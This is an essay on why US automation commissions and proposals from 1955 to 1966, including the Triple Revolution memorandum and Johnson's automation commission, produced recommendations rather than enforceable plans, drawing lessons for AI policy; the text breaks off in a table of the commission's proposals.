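# Why past automation commissions did not lead to plans, and what AI policy can learn from them

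## Automation and unemployment before 1964, and what counts as a plan

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines doing work that employers used to pay people to do. Governments have tried to prepare for it several times since the 1950s, through commissions, income experiments, retraining laws and forecasts, and artificial intelligence has made it a concern again. Most of the earlier efforts ended in recommendations that nobody was required to carry out. They began in the United States, where unemployment stayed above the level officials considered normal between 1954 and 1964, and many people blamed automation.

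Displacement, a narrower idea, means that particular workers lose their jobs, whatever happens to total employment. In 1963 *Life* magazine photographed a new machine tool, the Milwaukee-Matic, among the 18 workers it could replace. According to Akst's *Automation Anxiety*, a union official at a plant with one of these machines said the plant no longer needed 40 percent of its toolmakers or half of its machine operators. Those figures describe displacement but not technological unemployment, which depends on how many of those workers found other jobs.

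### Two explanations of high unemployment

Before the recession of 1953–54, the American unemployment rate had been as low as 2 or 3 percent. It fell to about 4 percent in the boom of 1956 and early 1957 and was not that low again through 1964. It reached 7 percent in the early 1960s, was 5.6 percent in the autumn of 1963, and averaged 5.2 percent in 1964. Economists worried most about the rate in good years, which rose gradually from one recovery to the next.

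President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, chaired by Walter Heller, gave the demand explanation for unemployment, which was that the country was spending too little. It blamed "fiscal drag". Under a progressive income tax, federal revenue rises faster than incomes, so in each recovery the government took in more money without spending correspondingly more. This left households and firms with less to spend, and the recovery stalled before it reached full employment. The Council proposed a tax cut, initially of $10 billion and eventually of $13 billion, to raise aggregate demand (total spending on goods and services) until unemployment fell to an "interim" target of 4 percent. It accepted that machines displaced workers but denied that this displacement had grown since the Second World War, and it expected employers who ran short of skilled people to train them.

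According to the structural explanation, unemployment results from a mismatch between workers and the jobs that technology leaves. Its leading advocate, the labor economist Charles Killingsworth, argued that demand for labor had undergone a "twist". Farming was shrinking while education, health care and research grew, so employers wanted fewer people with little schooling and more with a great deal of it. Killingsworth (1979) looked back on the dispute in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* and pointed to unemployment rates that had risen among less-educated workers and fallen among the better educated. On this view, a large tax cut would create many jobs for highly educated workers, who were already scarce, and inflation would set in before the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent.

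Both explanations had supporters high in government. William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1961 that unemployment was largely structural, and the Council told the same committee that the real cause was inadequate demand. According to Time's *The Economy*, Kennedy then called the two sides to the White House, where they agreed that they differed only in emphasis. But while the Council was asking for its $13 billion tax cut, Congress was appropriating only about $130 million for training under the retraining act of 1962.

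Two pieces of evidence persuaded most economists that the Council was right. The first was a 1961 staff study for Congress, mainly the work of Edward Kalachek. He used data from 1948 to 1957 to predict unemployment in each occupation and industry in 1960, given the national rate. If automation were creating a new kind of joblessness, blue-collar workers should have done worse than predicted, but most of the groups that looked vulnerable did better. Killingsworth objected that no structuralist had claimed a sudden change in 1957, or had said that demand was adequate in the years that followed. His objection is partly fair. Kalachek's result is evidence against a sudden wave of factory automation, which was the popular fear, but it hardly tests whether there was a slow shift against people with little schooling.

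The second piece of evidence was the fall in unemployment after Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964. The rate dropped from 5.4 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 and to 3.3 percent early in 1969. Killingsworth attributed 1.6 points of that 2.1-point fall to other causes:

- The Vietnam War moved young men into the army or into college, which took off 0.9 points.
- Officials began to count people in certain government work programs as employed, and the programs grew, which took off 0.5 points.
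- Further changes of definition in 1967 took off 0.2 points.

Without these, by this estimate, the rate would have stopped at about 4.9 percent. The estimate comes from a participant in the debate, and some of the same evidence can also support the other side. Killingsworth noted that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defense industries, but military orders are government spending, and they raise demand just as a tax cut does. The figures weaken the claim that the tax cut alone lowered unemployment, but they do not show that strong demand failed to lower it. *The Business Cycle in a Changing World*, a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, took the middle position that weak demand was a major cause of unemployment for much of the period after 1951, but that economists still needed better ways to tell when general tax and monetary policy was the right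 response.

The dispute matters for planning because who has to act depends on the cause of unemployment. If the cause is weak demand, Congress can change taxes or spending without knowing which jobs machines will replace next. If the cause is structural, somebody has to find out which workers are losing their jobs, where they live and what they could learn to do, and pay for their training.

### What a commission can and cannot do

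A government commission is a temporary group that a legislature or an executive appoints to study a problem and report on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts 174 that Congress created between 1989 and 2025. Legislators use commissions to learn, since a panel of experts can spend a year or more on one subject. They also use them to build agreement, because members from both parties, or from business and labor, can bargain in private and the result looks less partisan. Critics see a third motive, avoiding blame. A legislator who votes for a commission gets credit for facing a controversial problem without taking a position on it, and nobody has to vote on a remedy while the commission is working. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, because the same statute serves all of them.

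Unlike a law, a commission's report cannot order an agency to act, give it powers or authorize money. The Congressional Research Service explains that a commission's recommendations are only advisory, and that in most cases Congress need not respond to them. Congress can bind itself in advance, as it did for military base closures, where a commission's list took effect after the president approved it unless Congress rejected the whole list. Congress made no such arrangement for automation.

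### From the 1955 hearings to Johnson's letter

Congress first took up automation in 1955, a prosperous year. The Employment Act of 1946 already required the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, a standing committee of senators and representatives, to keep studying employment. The committee assigned automation to a subcommittee led by Representative Wright Patman of Texas, which heard more than twenty witnesses over nine days, including the president of General Electric, the union leader Walter Reuther and the engineer Vannevar Bush.

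*Automation and Technological Change* (1955), a report by a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, concluded that automation would directly affect only a small, though conspicuous, part of the labor force. None of the subcommittee's witnesses, including the union presidents, opposed automation. The subcommittee warned against relying on new industries such as electronics to absorb displaced workers, because those industries were highly automated from the start. It had more hope for jobs servicing the new products, such as those of garage mechanics and television repairmen. It expected real hardship for middle-aged workers whose skills lost their value, and for towns like Altoona, Pennsylvania, where the railroads' change to diesel engines had helped to cause lasting unemployment. Its members worried most about a shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled labor, at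 a time when the Soviet Union was graduating engineers at nearly twice the American rate.

The subcommittee made eleven recommendations. It said the most important by far was for everyone, public and private, to keep the economy prosperous so that people who lost one job could find another. It saw no need for broad new economic legislation. It asked for more secondary and higher education, programs for local pockets of unemployment, a better public employment service, and better statistics on productivity and occupations. It also said that employers should treat retraining as a cost of automation, that unions should not defend the status quo blindly, and that everyone concerned should keep studying the subject.

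The next inquiry came from the White House in February 1961, during a recession, when Kennedy created the President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy by executive order. It had seven members from labor, seven from management and five from the public, plus the secretaries of labor and commerce. Its report on automation, dated January 11, 1962, appears in full in the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). The committee stated that automation had caused some unemployment but admitted that it could not tell how much from the available data. It also listed slow growth, the 1960–61 recession, foreign competition, racial and other discrimination, and poor schooling as causes, without ranking them, and so in effect accepted both explanations.

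Its eleven recommendations went further than those of 1955. They included public subsistence payments for displaced workers in retraining, minimum federal standards for unemployment benefits, public money to help unemployed people move, and a list of public works ready to start "if the manpower situation warrants this". The committee said the government should consider cutting taxes if an "intolerable manpower surplus" remained. It did not say what level of unemployment would warrant the works or count as intolerable.

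The committee disagreed about working hours. The majority preferred full employment to a shorter week for the time being. Five union leaders, including Reuther and George Meany, replied in a footnote that unless unemployment fell substantially in the near future, a general cut in hours would be necessary, through both bargaining and law. Two members dissented from the report itself. Henry Ford II argued that productivity was not accelerating, and that retraining helps people find jobs but does not create them. The economist Arthur Burns knew of no evidence that technology was a major cause of recent unemployment, and feared that generous benefits, brought in quickly, would raise unemployment permanently. Burns also complained that most of the recommendations were so vague that they "may mean much or little", which would let any interest group claim the committee's authority for its own program.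 For example, the signatories could agree on "adequate leadtime" before a company automates because they did not have to specify a number of weeks.

Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation* (1962) called the problem "as important as any we face" and thanked the committee, but did not say which recommendations the administration would adopt. Two years later, Lyndon Johnson praised the same report as "magnificent" and asked the committee to study automation again. In his *Remarks to the Members of the President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy* (1964), Johnson said Kennedy's last request to the members had been to return to the subject.

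Several senators wanted a new body instead. Jacob Javits of New York had introduced a resolution for a presidential commission in July 1963, and other proposals followed. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* of March 9, 1964, Johnson asked Congress for a national commission that would study trends in technology and recommend "the most constructive action that can be taken". He enclosed a draft bill. The administration had already won the tax cut, its main remedy for unemployment, so the commission would begin work after the largest decision had been made. Johnson signed the law creating the commission on August 19, 1964, according to its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

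### Five questions for a plan

In this report, a plan is a proposal that answers five questions. This definition is stricter than that of officials and journalists, who use the word for almost any list of proposals. It was created for this report, and none of the bodies described here set out to meet it.

1. Who acts? The answer is a particular agency, officer or company, since "industry" or "society" cannot be held to a task.
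2. Under what legal authority? It may be an existing statute, a new one or a binding contract.
3. With what money? A full answer gives an amount and a source.
4. At what date or signal? The signal may be a trigger, a measurable threshold, set in advance, that starts a policy without a new vote. An example would be extra unemployment benefits that begin when a state's jobless rate passes a stated figure.
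5. Who checks? Somebody has to find out whether the work was done and report on it.

The questions test whether anyone could carry out a proposal, not whether the proposal is wise. The results for the 1955 recommendations are below.

| Question | Answer in the 1955 recommendations |
|---|---|
| Who acts? | Federal agencies, Congress, states, localities, employers and unions, mostly without a division of tasks |
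| Legal authority? | The Employment Act of 1946 for general economic policy; nothing that obliges employers to retrain anyone |
| Money? | No public sum; employers should pay for displacement and retraining out of their savings from automation |
| Date or signal? | None |
| Who checks? | The subcommittee would regularly review technology and job statistics; nobody would check whether the others had acted |

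By this test the 1955 report is not a plan. It offered none because employment was high and existing law was judged sufficient. *Lessons From 1955* (Frazier 2025) nevertheless treats the report as a blueprint for AI policy and praises it for urging Congress to legislate three to five years ahead. The report did recommend that public policy look that far ahead, but it also advised that no broad economic legislation was needed. Few people would now argue against its aims, such as better labor statistics and help for towns that lose their main employer.

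The Joint Committee on the Economic Report came closest to setting a trigger when it warned, in a passage on the business cycle, that a significant recession might create new problems and make the pains of adjustment much worse. The subcommittee did not specify an unemployment rate at which action should begin, or what that action would be. A recession began in 1957, two years after the hearings, but it triggered none of the recommendations.

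## The Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964

Thirteen days after Johnson asked Congress for a commission on automation, a private group told him he would have to go much further. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent the president an open memorandum, with copies for the leaders of both houses of Congress and the secretary of labor. In a covering letter dated March 22, the members welcomed the War on Poverty and the planned commission but said such tactics seemed "bound to fall short".

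The three revolutions were in production, weapons and human rights. The committee argued that nuclear weapons had made war useless for settling conflicts, and that people everywhere were demanding full rights, as the civil rights movement was doing in the United States. Most of the text dealt with production and "cybernation", the 1960s word for combining computers with self-regulating machines.

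### Ferry, Theobald and the signers

W. H. Ferry, a vice president of the Fund for the Republic, led the project from the Fund's Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, Ferry prepared the text with Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, and the economist Robert Theobald. The printed version carries 34 names, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, and Michael Harrington, whose book *The Other America* had drawn attention to poverty. The signers also included the Detroit auto worker James Boggs, Tom Hayden of Students for a Democratic Society, and Bayard Rustin, who had organized the March on Washington. Myrdal added that he agreed with the statement broadly, "though not entirely so".

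Theobald supplied the central idea. In May 1963 *The Nation* had given him a whole issue, which he published later that year as the book *Free Men and Free Markets*. Economists had traditionally studied how to distribute scarce resources, but Theobald thought the main problem was now abundance. As The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History* (2013) recounts, he expected new technology to release so much labor and capital that the rich would take all the gains. Unemployment would rise among the unskilled, older workers, young people and minorities, and "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would prevent it. He thought retraining, unemployment insurance and Social Security were too piecemeal to help, and proposed an unconditional payment to every citizen.

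Theobald also made a moral argument that did not depend on this forecast. He wrote that most Americans could support the poor minority without damaging their own economic position, and that a 21st-century historian would wonder why they had not.

### The argument and the demands

The Ad Hoc Committee built its case in four steps:

1. Cybernation makes almost unlimited output possible and needs less and less human labor.
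2. Most people get their income, and with it their ability to buy things, from a job.
3. People who lose their jobs receive only small public payments, so they buy little. Companies then produce less than they could, and more workers lose their jobs.
4. The country can therefore distribute what it is able to produce only if people receive an income whether or not they work.

The third step is an argument about weak demand, and Kennedy's economic advisers could have accepted much of it. But unlike them, the committee denied that extra spending could restore full employment, because it believed that machines were improving faster than many people could keep up with. It also thought that military and space programs, which took up a tenth of national output, were hiding the problem. It estimated that these programs, which Johnson had begun to trim, supported 6 to 8 million jobs directly and at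 least as many indirectly.

The main demand was "an adequate income as a matter of right" for every individual and family. Such an income floor, a minimum income that the state guarantees, would replace unemployment insurance, relief and the other existing payments. Since the change would take time, the committee also proposed nine programs for the transition, including:

- federal training for an extra 100,000 teachers a year
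- public works, such as dams, ports and recreation centers, at $2 billion or more a year
- 700,000 to 1 million low-cost homes a year
- rapid transit, and public power stations burning coal from distressed areas
- higher taxes on excess profits, as part of a tax reform to redistribute income
- union bargaining on behalf of people whom machines had already put out of work
- government licensing to control the speed and direction of cybernation

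New planning bodies at local, regional and federal level would collect data on the effects of cybernation and guide the whole effort.

These programs were small compared with the problem the committee described. It estimated that each $1 billion of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so $2 billion would create at most 400,000. Yet it believed that more than 8 million people wanted work but had none. The committee said it would be deceptive to present public investment as a route to full employment. In a footnote, Boggs and Theobald, the memorandum's principal theorist, rejected the nine programs, which were its most detailed proposals. They expected machines to fill any new conventional jobs, and thought the programs better suited to the old economy of scarcity than to the transition to abundance.

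### Testing the figures

The committee reported that output per hour of work had risen by an average of more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, and it expected faster growth "from now on". The postwar average was about 3 percent. But the economy was recovering from a recession from 1961 to 1963, and output per hour usually rises quickly in a recovery because companies get more out of the staff and equipment they already have. Productivity in the whole economy has generally grown by 2 percent a year or less since the 1960s, according to a retrospective essay in The American Interest.

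The sociologist Daniel Bell, who also sat on Johnson's automation commission, attacked the committee in "The Bogey of Automation", an August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books. Bell pointed out that farming had considerably raised even the postwar average, because output per hour there had grown by 5.7 percent a year as surplus workers left for the factories. In manufacturing it had grown by only 2.5 percent a year. Donald Michael, a researcher who had helped to popularize the word cybernation, replied in the same magazine that measures of productivity were crude and that the result depended on the years chosen. His objection to Bell's averages is fair, but it weakens the committee's case more, since the committee relied on just three years.

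The memorandum's second main figure was the unemployment rate, which had stayed at or above 5.5 percent in the 1960s. The rate was about 15 percent for teenagers and 30 percent for Black teenagers. The committee argued that the official total of 4 million unemployed left out another 4 million people, mainly those who had stopped looking for work because they expected to find none.

The official unemployment rate proved to be largely cyclical. It fell below 5 percent in 1965, stood at 4.1 percent as 1966 began, and reached a low of 3.4 percent in 1968–69. Theobald had said that no conceivable growth could bring unemployment down like this, but growth did. In 1966 the automation commission said of the belief in an economic transformation, "We dissent from this view." The Vietnam War makes it harder to judge the committee's prediction that unemployment would rise, because the committee had always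 said that military spending held unemployment down. But Killingsworth estimated that without the war and the changes of definition, the rate would have been about 4.9 percent, which is still lower than the rate in 1964.

The most striking statistic was that private industry "through its own efforts" had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. Ben Seligman, a union research director who signed the memorandum, gave the breakdown in a 1964 article in Commentary, where the period runs to 1963:

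| Source of new nonfarm jobs | Share |
|---|---|
| Federal, state and local government | 46% |
| Government purchases | 19% |
| Nonprofit institutions | 16% |
| Private demand, part-time jobs | 14% |
| Private demand, full-time jobs | 5% |

The 200,000 figure covers only the last row. It leaves out about 600,000 part-time jobs that private customers paid for and about 800,000 jobs that depended on government orders, many of them at private companies. The count also begins in 1957, at the end of a boom, and spans two recessions. It is evidence that private demand was weak in those years, but it can't show that private industry had lost the ability to create jobs.

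### Could more spending have created the jobs?

Bell and Seligman both calculated that rising productivity required about 2 million new jobs a year to keep unemployment from growing, and that young people entering the labor force required another 1.5 million. They disagreed about whether higher demand could produce those jobs.

Seligman gave the best defense of the memorandum's pessimism. He wrote that the tax cut might add $30 billion to demand but would do little for miners, packinghouse workers and railroad workers whose skills nobody wanted any more. Cars, steel, food processing and clothing were mature industries, and he thought their sales were highly unlikely to grow enough to replace the lost jobs. His proposals were more modest than the committee's. He wanted public works for several million unskilled people, and cash for the million or more who were unlikely ever to work again.

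Bell answered with the example of Detroit, where car sales had recovered, employment had grown, and unemployment was below the national average by the summer of 1965. One good year in one industry cannot settle the question, but Seligman had named that industry. Bell also cited a survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees, in which computers had displaced only 1,628 people over three years. No more than 2 percent of the displaced workers had lost their jobs, because the government was growing and could reassign the rest. Bell concluded that a slow economy, held back by the policies of the Eisenhower years, had caused the unemployment.

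Bell's recommendations were closer to the committee's than his tone suggests. He favored direct public spending on housing, transport, medical care and education over further tax cuts. He thought meeting these needs would take the country's entire labor force, whereas the committee expected machines to do much of that work too.

Robert Cunningham, a philosopher writing in the conservative journal Modern Age, objected that automation would be expensive. The committee had said that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced. Cunningham quoted an estimate by the economist Yale Brozen that automating American manufacturing as fully as possible would cost $2.5 trillion, at a time when manufacturers spent about $15 billion a year on new plant and equipment. Some machines were surely as cheap as the committee said, but if Brozen's estimate was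 right, automation could not have spread through the whole economy in a few years.

Cunningham also doubted that abundance would end the need for work. If the average family's income rose from $7,000 to $50,000, he argued, people would still want things they did not have, and others could earn a living by supplying them. This would hold as long as people could supply something more cheaply than machines. His argument is strong against the idea that wealth itself abolishes jobs, but weaker if a machine could do every job at lower cost, and no such machine existed in 1964.

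The committee's forecast was better for factories than for the economy as a whole. As the essay in The American Interest notes, manufacturing productivity kept rising at close to 3 percent a year while manufacturing's share of employment shrank. After 2000 the number of factory jobs fell as well. Trade and outsourcing caused much of that loss, and by some economists' estimates most of it. The committee's warning about exclusion was also partly right. From the mid-1970s, workers in the middle of the pay scale, whose jobs were easier to automate, fell behind those at the top and bottom. But most of them still had jobs, whereas the committee had predicted a permanent jobless class. Michael had been more careful, writing that cybernation would "disrupt" the labor market, a word meant to cover people who stayed employed while the content and status of their jobs changed.

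### Reception and the five questions

More than 500 newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum within about a year, by Cunningham's count. Most of the coverage focused on the guaranteed income. The *Chicago Tribune* titled its editorial "The More Abundant Hell", and Life (1964) called the proposal an "abrupt leap into socialism". Ferry complained that many readers thought the committee was recommending a life of beer and television. Some writers further to the left welcomed the analysis. *Beyond Automation* (Crowley and Crowley, 1964) took it as evidence that capitalism was breaking down.

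Lee White, an assistant special counsel to Johnson, replied for the White House on April 6. He thanked Ferry and listed what the president was already doing: the anti-poverty bill, a committee on the economic effects of changes in defense spending, and the request for a commission on technology. White promised "thoughtful consideration" of the memorandum's recommendations but did not mention a guaranteed income. Even before the commission existed, the administration could point to it in answering people who wanted something more drastic.

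The committee complained that the government's existing measures were too disconnected to count as a plan, but its own proposals are not much better on the five questions.

| Question | Guaranteed income | Transitional programs |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | "Society", through its "appropriate legal and governmental institutions" | Mainly the federal government, with unions and new planning bodies |
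| Legal authority? | None named | Existing licensing, tax and minimum-wage powers for some; none named for the rest |
| Money? | No amount per family and no total | At least $2 billion a year for public works and "several billions" in all, partly from an excess profits tax |
| Date or signal? | None | None |
| Who checks? | Nobody named | Planning bodies would study the effects of cybernation, but nobody would check that the programs went ahead |

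The memorandum's most important omission is the amount of the guaranteed income. A writer for the free-market foundation FEE observed in 1966 that the cost of such a program depends on how large an income the government guarantees. The committee asked only for an "adequate" income, so Congress could not have estimated the cost.

A signal would also have been hard to design. In 1962, the United States Employment Service set up an early warning system to identify workers threatened by new machines or mass layoffs. According to Seligman, it did little good because not all employers would reveal their plans far enough ahead. The carmaker Studebaker gave 7,000 workers one week's notice when it closed its operations in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963.

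### Influence on civil rights and basic income

The committee had told the civil rights movement that its demand for jobs could not succeed, because Black workers were trying to enter a system of work and income that was vanishing even for white workers. Martin Luther King Jr. took up the committee's phrase in *Remaining Awake Through a Great Revolution* (1968), a sermon he preached at the National Cathedral in Washington on March 31, four days before his murder. He described "a triple revolution" of automation and cybernation, nuclear weapons, and human rights, in a passage reprinted in Academe Blog's *Martin Luther King, Jr. Speaks to Our Time* (2017). King had already used the sermon's title for a speech at Morehouse College in 1959, so the title is not evidence of the committee's influence, but his three revolutions match the committee's exactly.

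King had also called for a guaranteed income in a 1967 book. In a passage that Remapping Debate (2013) quotes, he argued that a stable and certain income would give people dignity and the means to improve themselves. Other supporters also argued for it without relying on the forecast of mass unemployment. More than 1,000 university economists signed a letter supporting a guaranteed income in May 1968, and a presidential commission recommended one in 1969 as a remedy for poverty.

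Supporters of a guaranteed income could also draw on the negative income tax, whose principles the economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler had set out in the 1940s. It is a cash payment that is largest for families with no earnings and shrinks by a fixed share of each dollar earned. After the memorandum appeared, Ferry said the committee could have cited Friedman in its support. Cunningham did not believe automation was causing a crisis, but he still thought cash payments were better than the existing welfare programs for people who were both poor and unemployable. The memorandum made the guaranteed income better known, but much of the later support came from people who had never accepted the memorandum's account of machines and jobs.

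## The US automation commission of 1964–66: diagnosis and proposals

When Johnson signed the law creating the automation commission in August 1964, the unemployment rate was 5.1 percent. Congress's tax cut and the growing war in Vietnam had lowered it to 4.0 percent by early 1966, when the commission finished its report. The members concluded that machines had not caused the high unemployment of the previous decade, but they still proposed a much larger federal role in jobs, incomes and education.

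### Mandate and members

The U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 88-444* (1964), gave the commission five tasks:

- assess the past effects and the current pace of technological change
- identify the industries, occupations and places likely to lose jobs over the next ten years
- define the human and community needs that new technology could best serve
- find ways to steer technology toward those needs
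- recommend specific steps by which federal, state and local governments could promote technological change, help workers move to new jobs and places, and share the costs of displacement

Congress authorized up to $1 million for the commission and set a deadline of January 1, 1966. The commission could hold hearings, hire outside researchers and get information from any federal agency, and it would dissolve thirty days after it reported. The members first met in January 1965, about a year before the deadline, and their report is dated February 1966. They limited their study to the ten years that Congress had asked about.

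The law required fourteen members from outside the government, with at least four drawn equally from labor and management. Johnson's choices fall into four groups:

- **Unions:** Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers, Albert Hayes, a past president of the Machinists, and Walter Reuther of the Auto Workers
- **Business:** Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Edwin Land of Polaroid, Philip Sporn of American Electric Power, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM
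- **Universities:** the chairman, Howard Bowen, an economist who was president of the University of Iowa; the economist Robert Solow; the sociologist Daniel Bell; and Benjamin Aaron, a specialist in labor law
- **Others:** Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil rights organization; Robert Ryan, who ran a regional development corporation in Pennsylvania; and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, who ran her own firm

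McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes how the Johnson administration turned to economists for an authoritative answer to public alarm about automation. Only two of the commission's members were economists, but its diagnosis closely followed that of the Council of Economic Advisers. The Council's chairman also sat on a committee of ten senior officials who advised the commission, so the administration helped evaluate its own tax cut.

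Watson joined in July 1965, after another member died. He took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers, because IBM made and sold them. The commission's later proposal for a national computer network for filling jobs did present a conflict of interest. His withdrawal also left the proposal without the support of the member whose company knew most about building such a network.

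### Why the commission did not blame technology

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress distinguished displacement from total unemployment, summing up its view in the phrase "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Technological change helps determine which workers lose their jobs, and in which industries and towns, but the number of unemployed people and the time they spend looking for work depend mainly on total demand.

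For example, a mine that buys better equipment needs fewer miners. The country can then produce more, because the former miners can make something else. They will find jobs doing so if households, businesses and governments spend enough to buy the extra output. If spending does not keep up, unemployment rises.

The commission looked for signs that technological change had suddenly sped up. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, growth rose only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, and the earlier period included the Depression. The commission concluded that technological change had become faster, but without a sharp break.

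The commission also ordered studies of how long inventions take to spread. Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for new methods to spread faster than before. The commission inferred that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach even small-scale use and perhaps five more to have a large effect on the economy, so anything that would matter much by 1976 was probably already visible. The samples were small, and the members admitted that such case studies could not be conclusive.

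Two later writers think the diagnosis was right for its time. Akst called the report "sensible" and gave Bell some of the credit. In 2014, an economist writing on the blog Conversable Economist thought many colleagues could still agree with most of it, but would now worry at least as much about inequality as about unemployment.

### The arithmetic of unemployment

The commission supported its diagnosis with a simple rule. To keep the unemployment rate steady, output has to grow by a certain amount each year:

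growth needed = productivity growth + labor force growth − yearly fall in working hours

When each hour of work produces more, employers need fewer hours to make the same output, so output must grow to keep everyone employed. It must also grow to provide jobs for a larger labor force. Shorter working hours reduce the growth needed by spreading the same amount of work over more people. Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than these three changes together require.

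From 1953 to 1960 the labor force grew by 1.5 percent a year. Productivity in the whole economy, including government, grew at a postwar trend rate of 2.8 percent a year, and hours fell by about 0.3 percent a year. On these figures, output had to grow by 4.0 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising, but it grew by only 2.4 percent, 1.6 points too little. Yet the commission wrote that an extra 0.4 points of growth a year would have been enough.

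The difference comes from the commission's assumption, stated in a footnote, that productivity would have grown no faster than it actually did. The 2.8 percent trend covers 1947 to 1965, and productivity grew more slowly than that between 1953 and 1960. The commission did not give the lower rate, but its other figures imply about 1.6 percent.

| Percent a year, 1953–60 | With trend productivity | With recorded productivity |
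|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 2.8 | about 1.6 |
| Plus labor force growth | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minus fall in hours | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Growth needed | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Actual growth | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Gap | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The unemployment rate confirms the smaller gap. It rose from 2.9 percent in 1953 to 5.6 percent in 1960, about 0.4 points a year. A gap of 1.6 points a year would have raised it by about 11 points over those seven years.

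However, 0.4 points probably underestimates what the government needed to do. Productivity usually rises quickly when demand recovers, so faster growth in the 1950s would probably have raised productivity too, and some of the extra output would have created no jobs. The commission acknowledged that the quantities in its rule affect one another. The growth needed was probably between 2.8 and 4.0 percent a year.

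The main conclusion holds even at 4.0 percent. The economy grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953 and by 4.6 percent from 1960 to 1965, so it could grow fast enough. The commission blamed the high unemployment on "passive public policy". But it also expected the labor force to grow by 1.9 percent a year for the next five years, so output would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year just to keep unemployment from rising. The American economy had seldom grown by more than 3.5 percent a year for long. Unless the government managed demand better than it ever had over so long a period, technology would eliminate work and not just particular jobs.

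### The back of the line

The rule does not settle the dispute with the structuralists, who believed higher demand would create jobs the unemployed could not do. The commission answered them by comparing the labor market to a line of applicants, ordered by how attractive employers find them. Employers hire from the front and reach further back as demand rises. They may rank applicants by ability, or by race, sex or age, and they often use schooling as a rough screen even when the job does not require it.

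The commission tested this idea against the boom that followed the tax cut. In 1965 unemployment fell most among people with the least schooling:

| Schooling | Unemployment rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| High school only | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| College degree | 1.5% | 1.4% |

This is good evidence that people with little education could get many of the new jobs. But it covers only one year, and the structuralists had also predicted that inflation would begin before unemployment fell to 4 percent. The commission reported the beginnings of inflationary pressure when unemployment was 4.0 percent. It still wanted the government to keep reducing unemployment, and to train more people to relieve shortages of skilled labor.

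The commission also found that workers without a high school diploma had fallen further behind mainly because so many others now had one, rather than because jobs had become harder. The share of the labor force with at least four years of high school had risen from 43 percent in 1952 to 57.5 percent in 1965. Education therefore helps a person compete for jobs but does not by itself reduce the number of unemployed, since a worker who moves ahead pushes another back. The members wanted more education but did not think the country had to wait for it before reducing unemployment.

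The commission also warned about unemployment among nonwhite workers, which was 9.8 percent in 1964, about twice the white rate. It expected the rate to remain high, or even rise, unless Black workers entered the growing occupations faster than they had so far. Before the 1965 riots in Watts, a Black district of Los Angeles, a commission member's students had tested one obstacle, the trip to work, by taking buses from the center of Watts to workplaces around the city. Most trips took at least an hour and a half each way.

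### Proposals and costs

The commission's first recommendation was that the government keep demand high enough to bring the unemployment rate down to 3.5 percent or less by the beginning of 1967. It did not say whether to do this by changing taxes or spending, because nobody knew how much the Vietnam War would cost.

The commission proposed public jobs for people who would still be last in line for work, making the government an "employer of last resort". A federal agency would provide most of the money, and state and local governments, nonprofit institutions and federal agencies would hire the workers. These employers would have to pay at least the federal minimum wage, with a possible exception for young people, and could not use the program to replace existing staff. The commission counted 5.3 million possible jobs that required few skills, including 1.3 million in "national beautification",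 1.2 million in health care and 1.1 million in education.

The commission suggested starting with "perhaps $2 billion" for about 500,000 full-time jobs, or $4,000 a job, and expanding the program each year for five years. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, so the first stage would have employed about one in eight of them. The commission argued that these jobs would cost society almost nothing, since unemployed people already consume goods but produce nothing. That is a fair point about the country's resources, but Congress would still have had to fund the program.

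The members wanted an income floor for families who could not support themselves by working. They found the existing programs stingy and badly designed. Unemployment benefits averaged about 35 percent of former earnings, compared with more than 50 percent in most of the western European countries they studied. In June 1965, before finishing their report, they unanimously wrote to congressional leaders to ask for higher unemployment benefits, longer benefit periods and federal standards. Public assistance reached less than a quarter of the 35 million people in poverty, and payments fell by a dollar for every dollar a family earned.

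Press accounts put the proposed income floor at $3,000 a year, but the commission's chapter on income contains no such figure. FEE's *Income Without Work* (1966) said reformers favored $3,000 to $6,000 for a family of four before it introduced the commission's report, so the $3,000 figure was at least being discussed at the time. The commission gave only costs, reporting that existing proposals ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on the level of the floor, and that closing half the gap between poor families' incomes and the poverty line would cost $5 billion to $8 billion.

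Some of the press's confusion is understandable, because the report is inconsistent about how firm the proposal was. In the chapter on income, the commission only suggested that Congress give "serious study" to a negative income tax and declined to make detailed recommendations. In the closing summary, it recommended outright that economic security be guaranteed by a floor under family income.

The other main proposals had less to do with income than with finding and preparing for work.

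| Proposal | What would change | Cost given |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen years of free education | Two free years after high school, at community colleges and technical schools | None |
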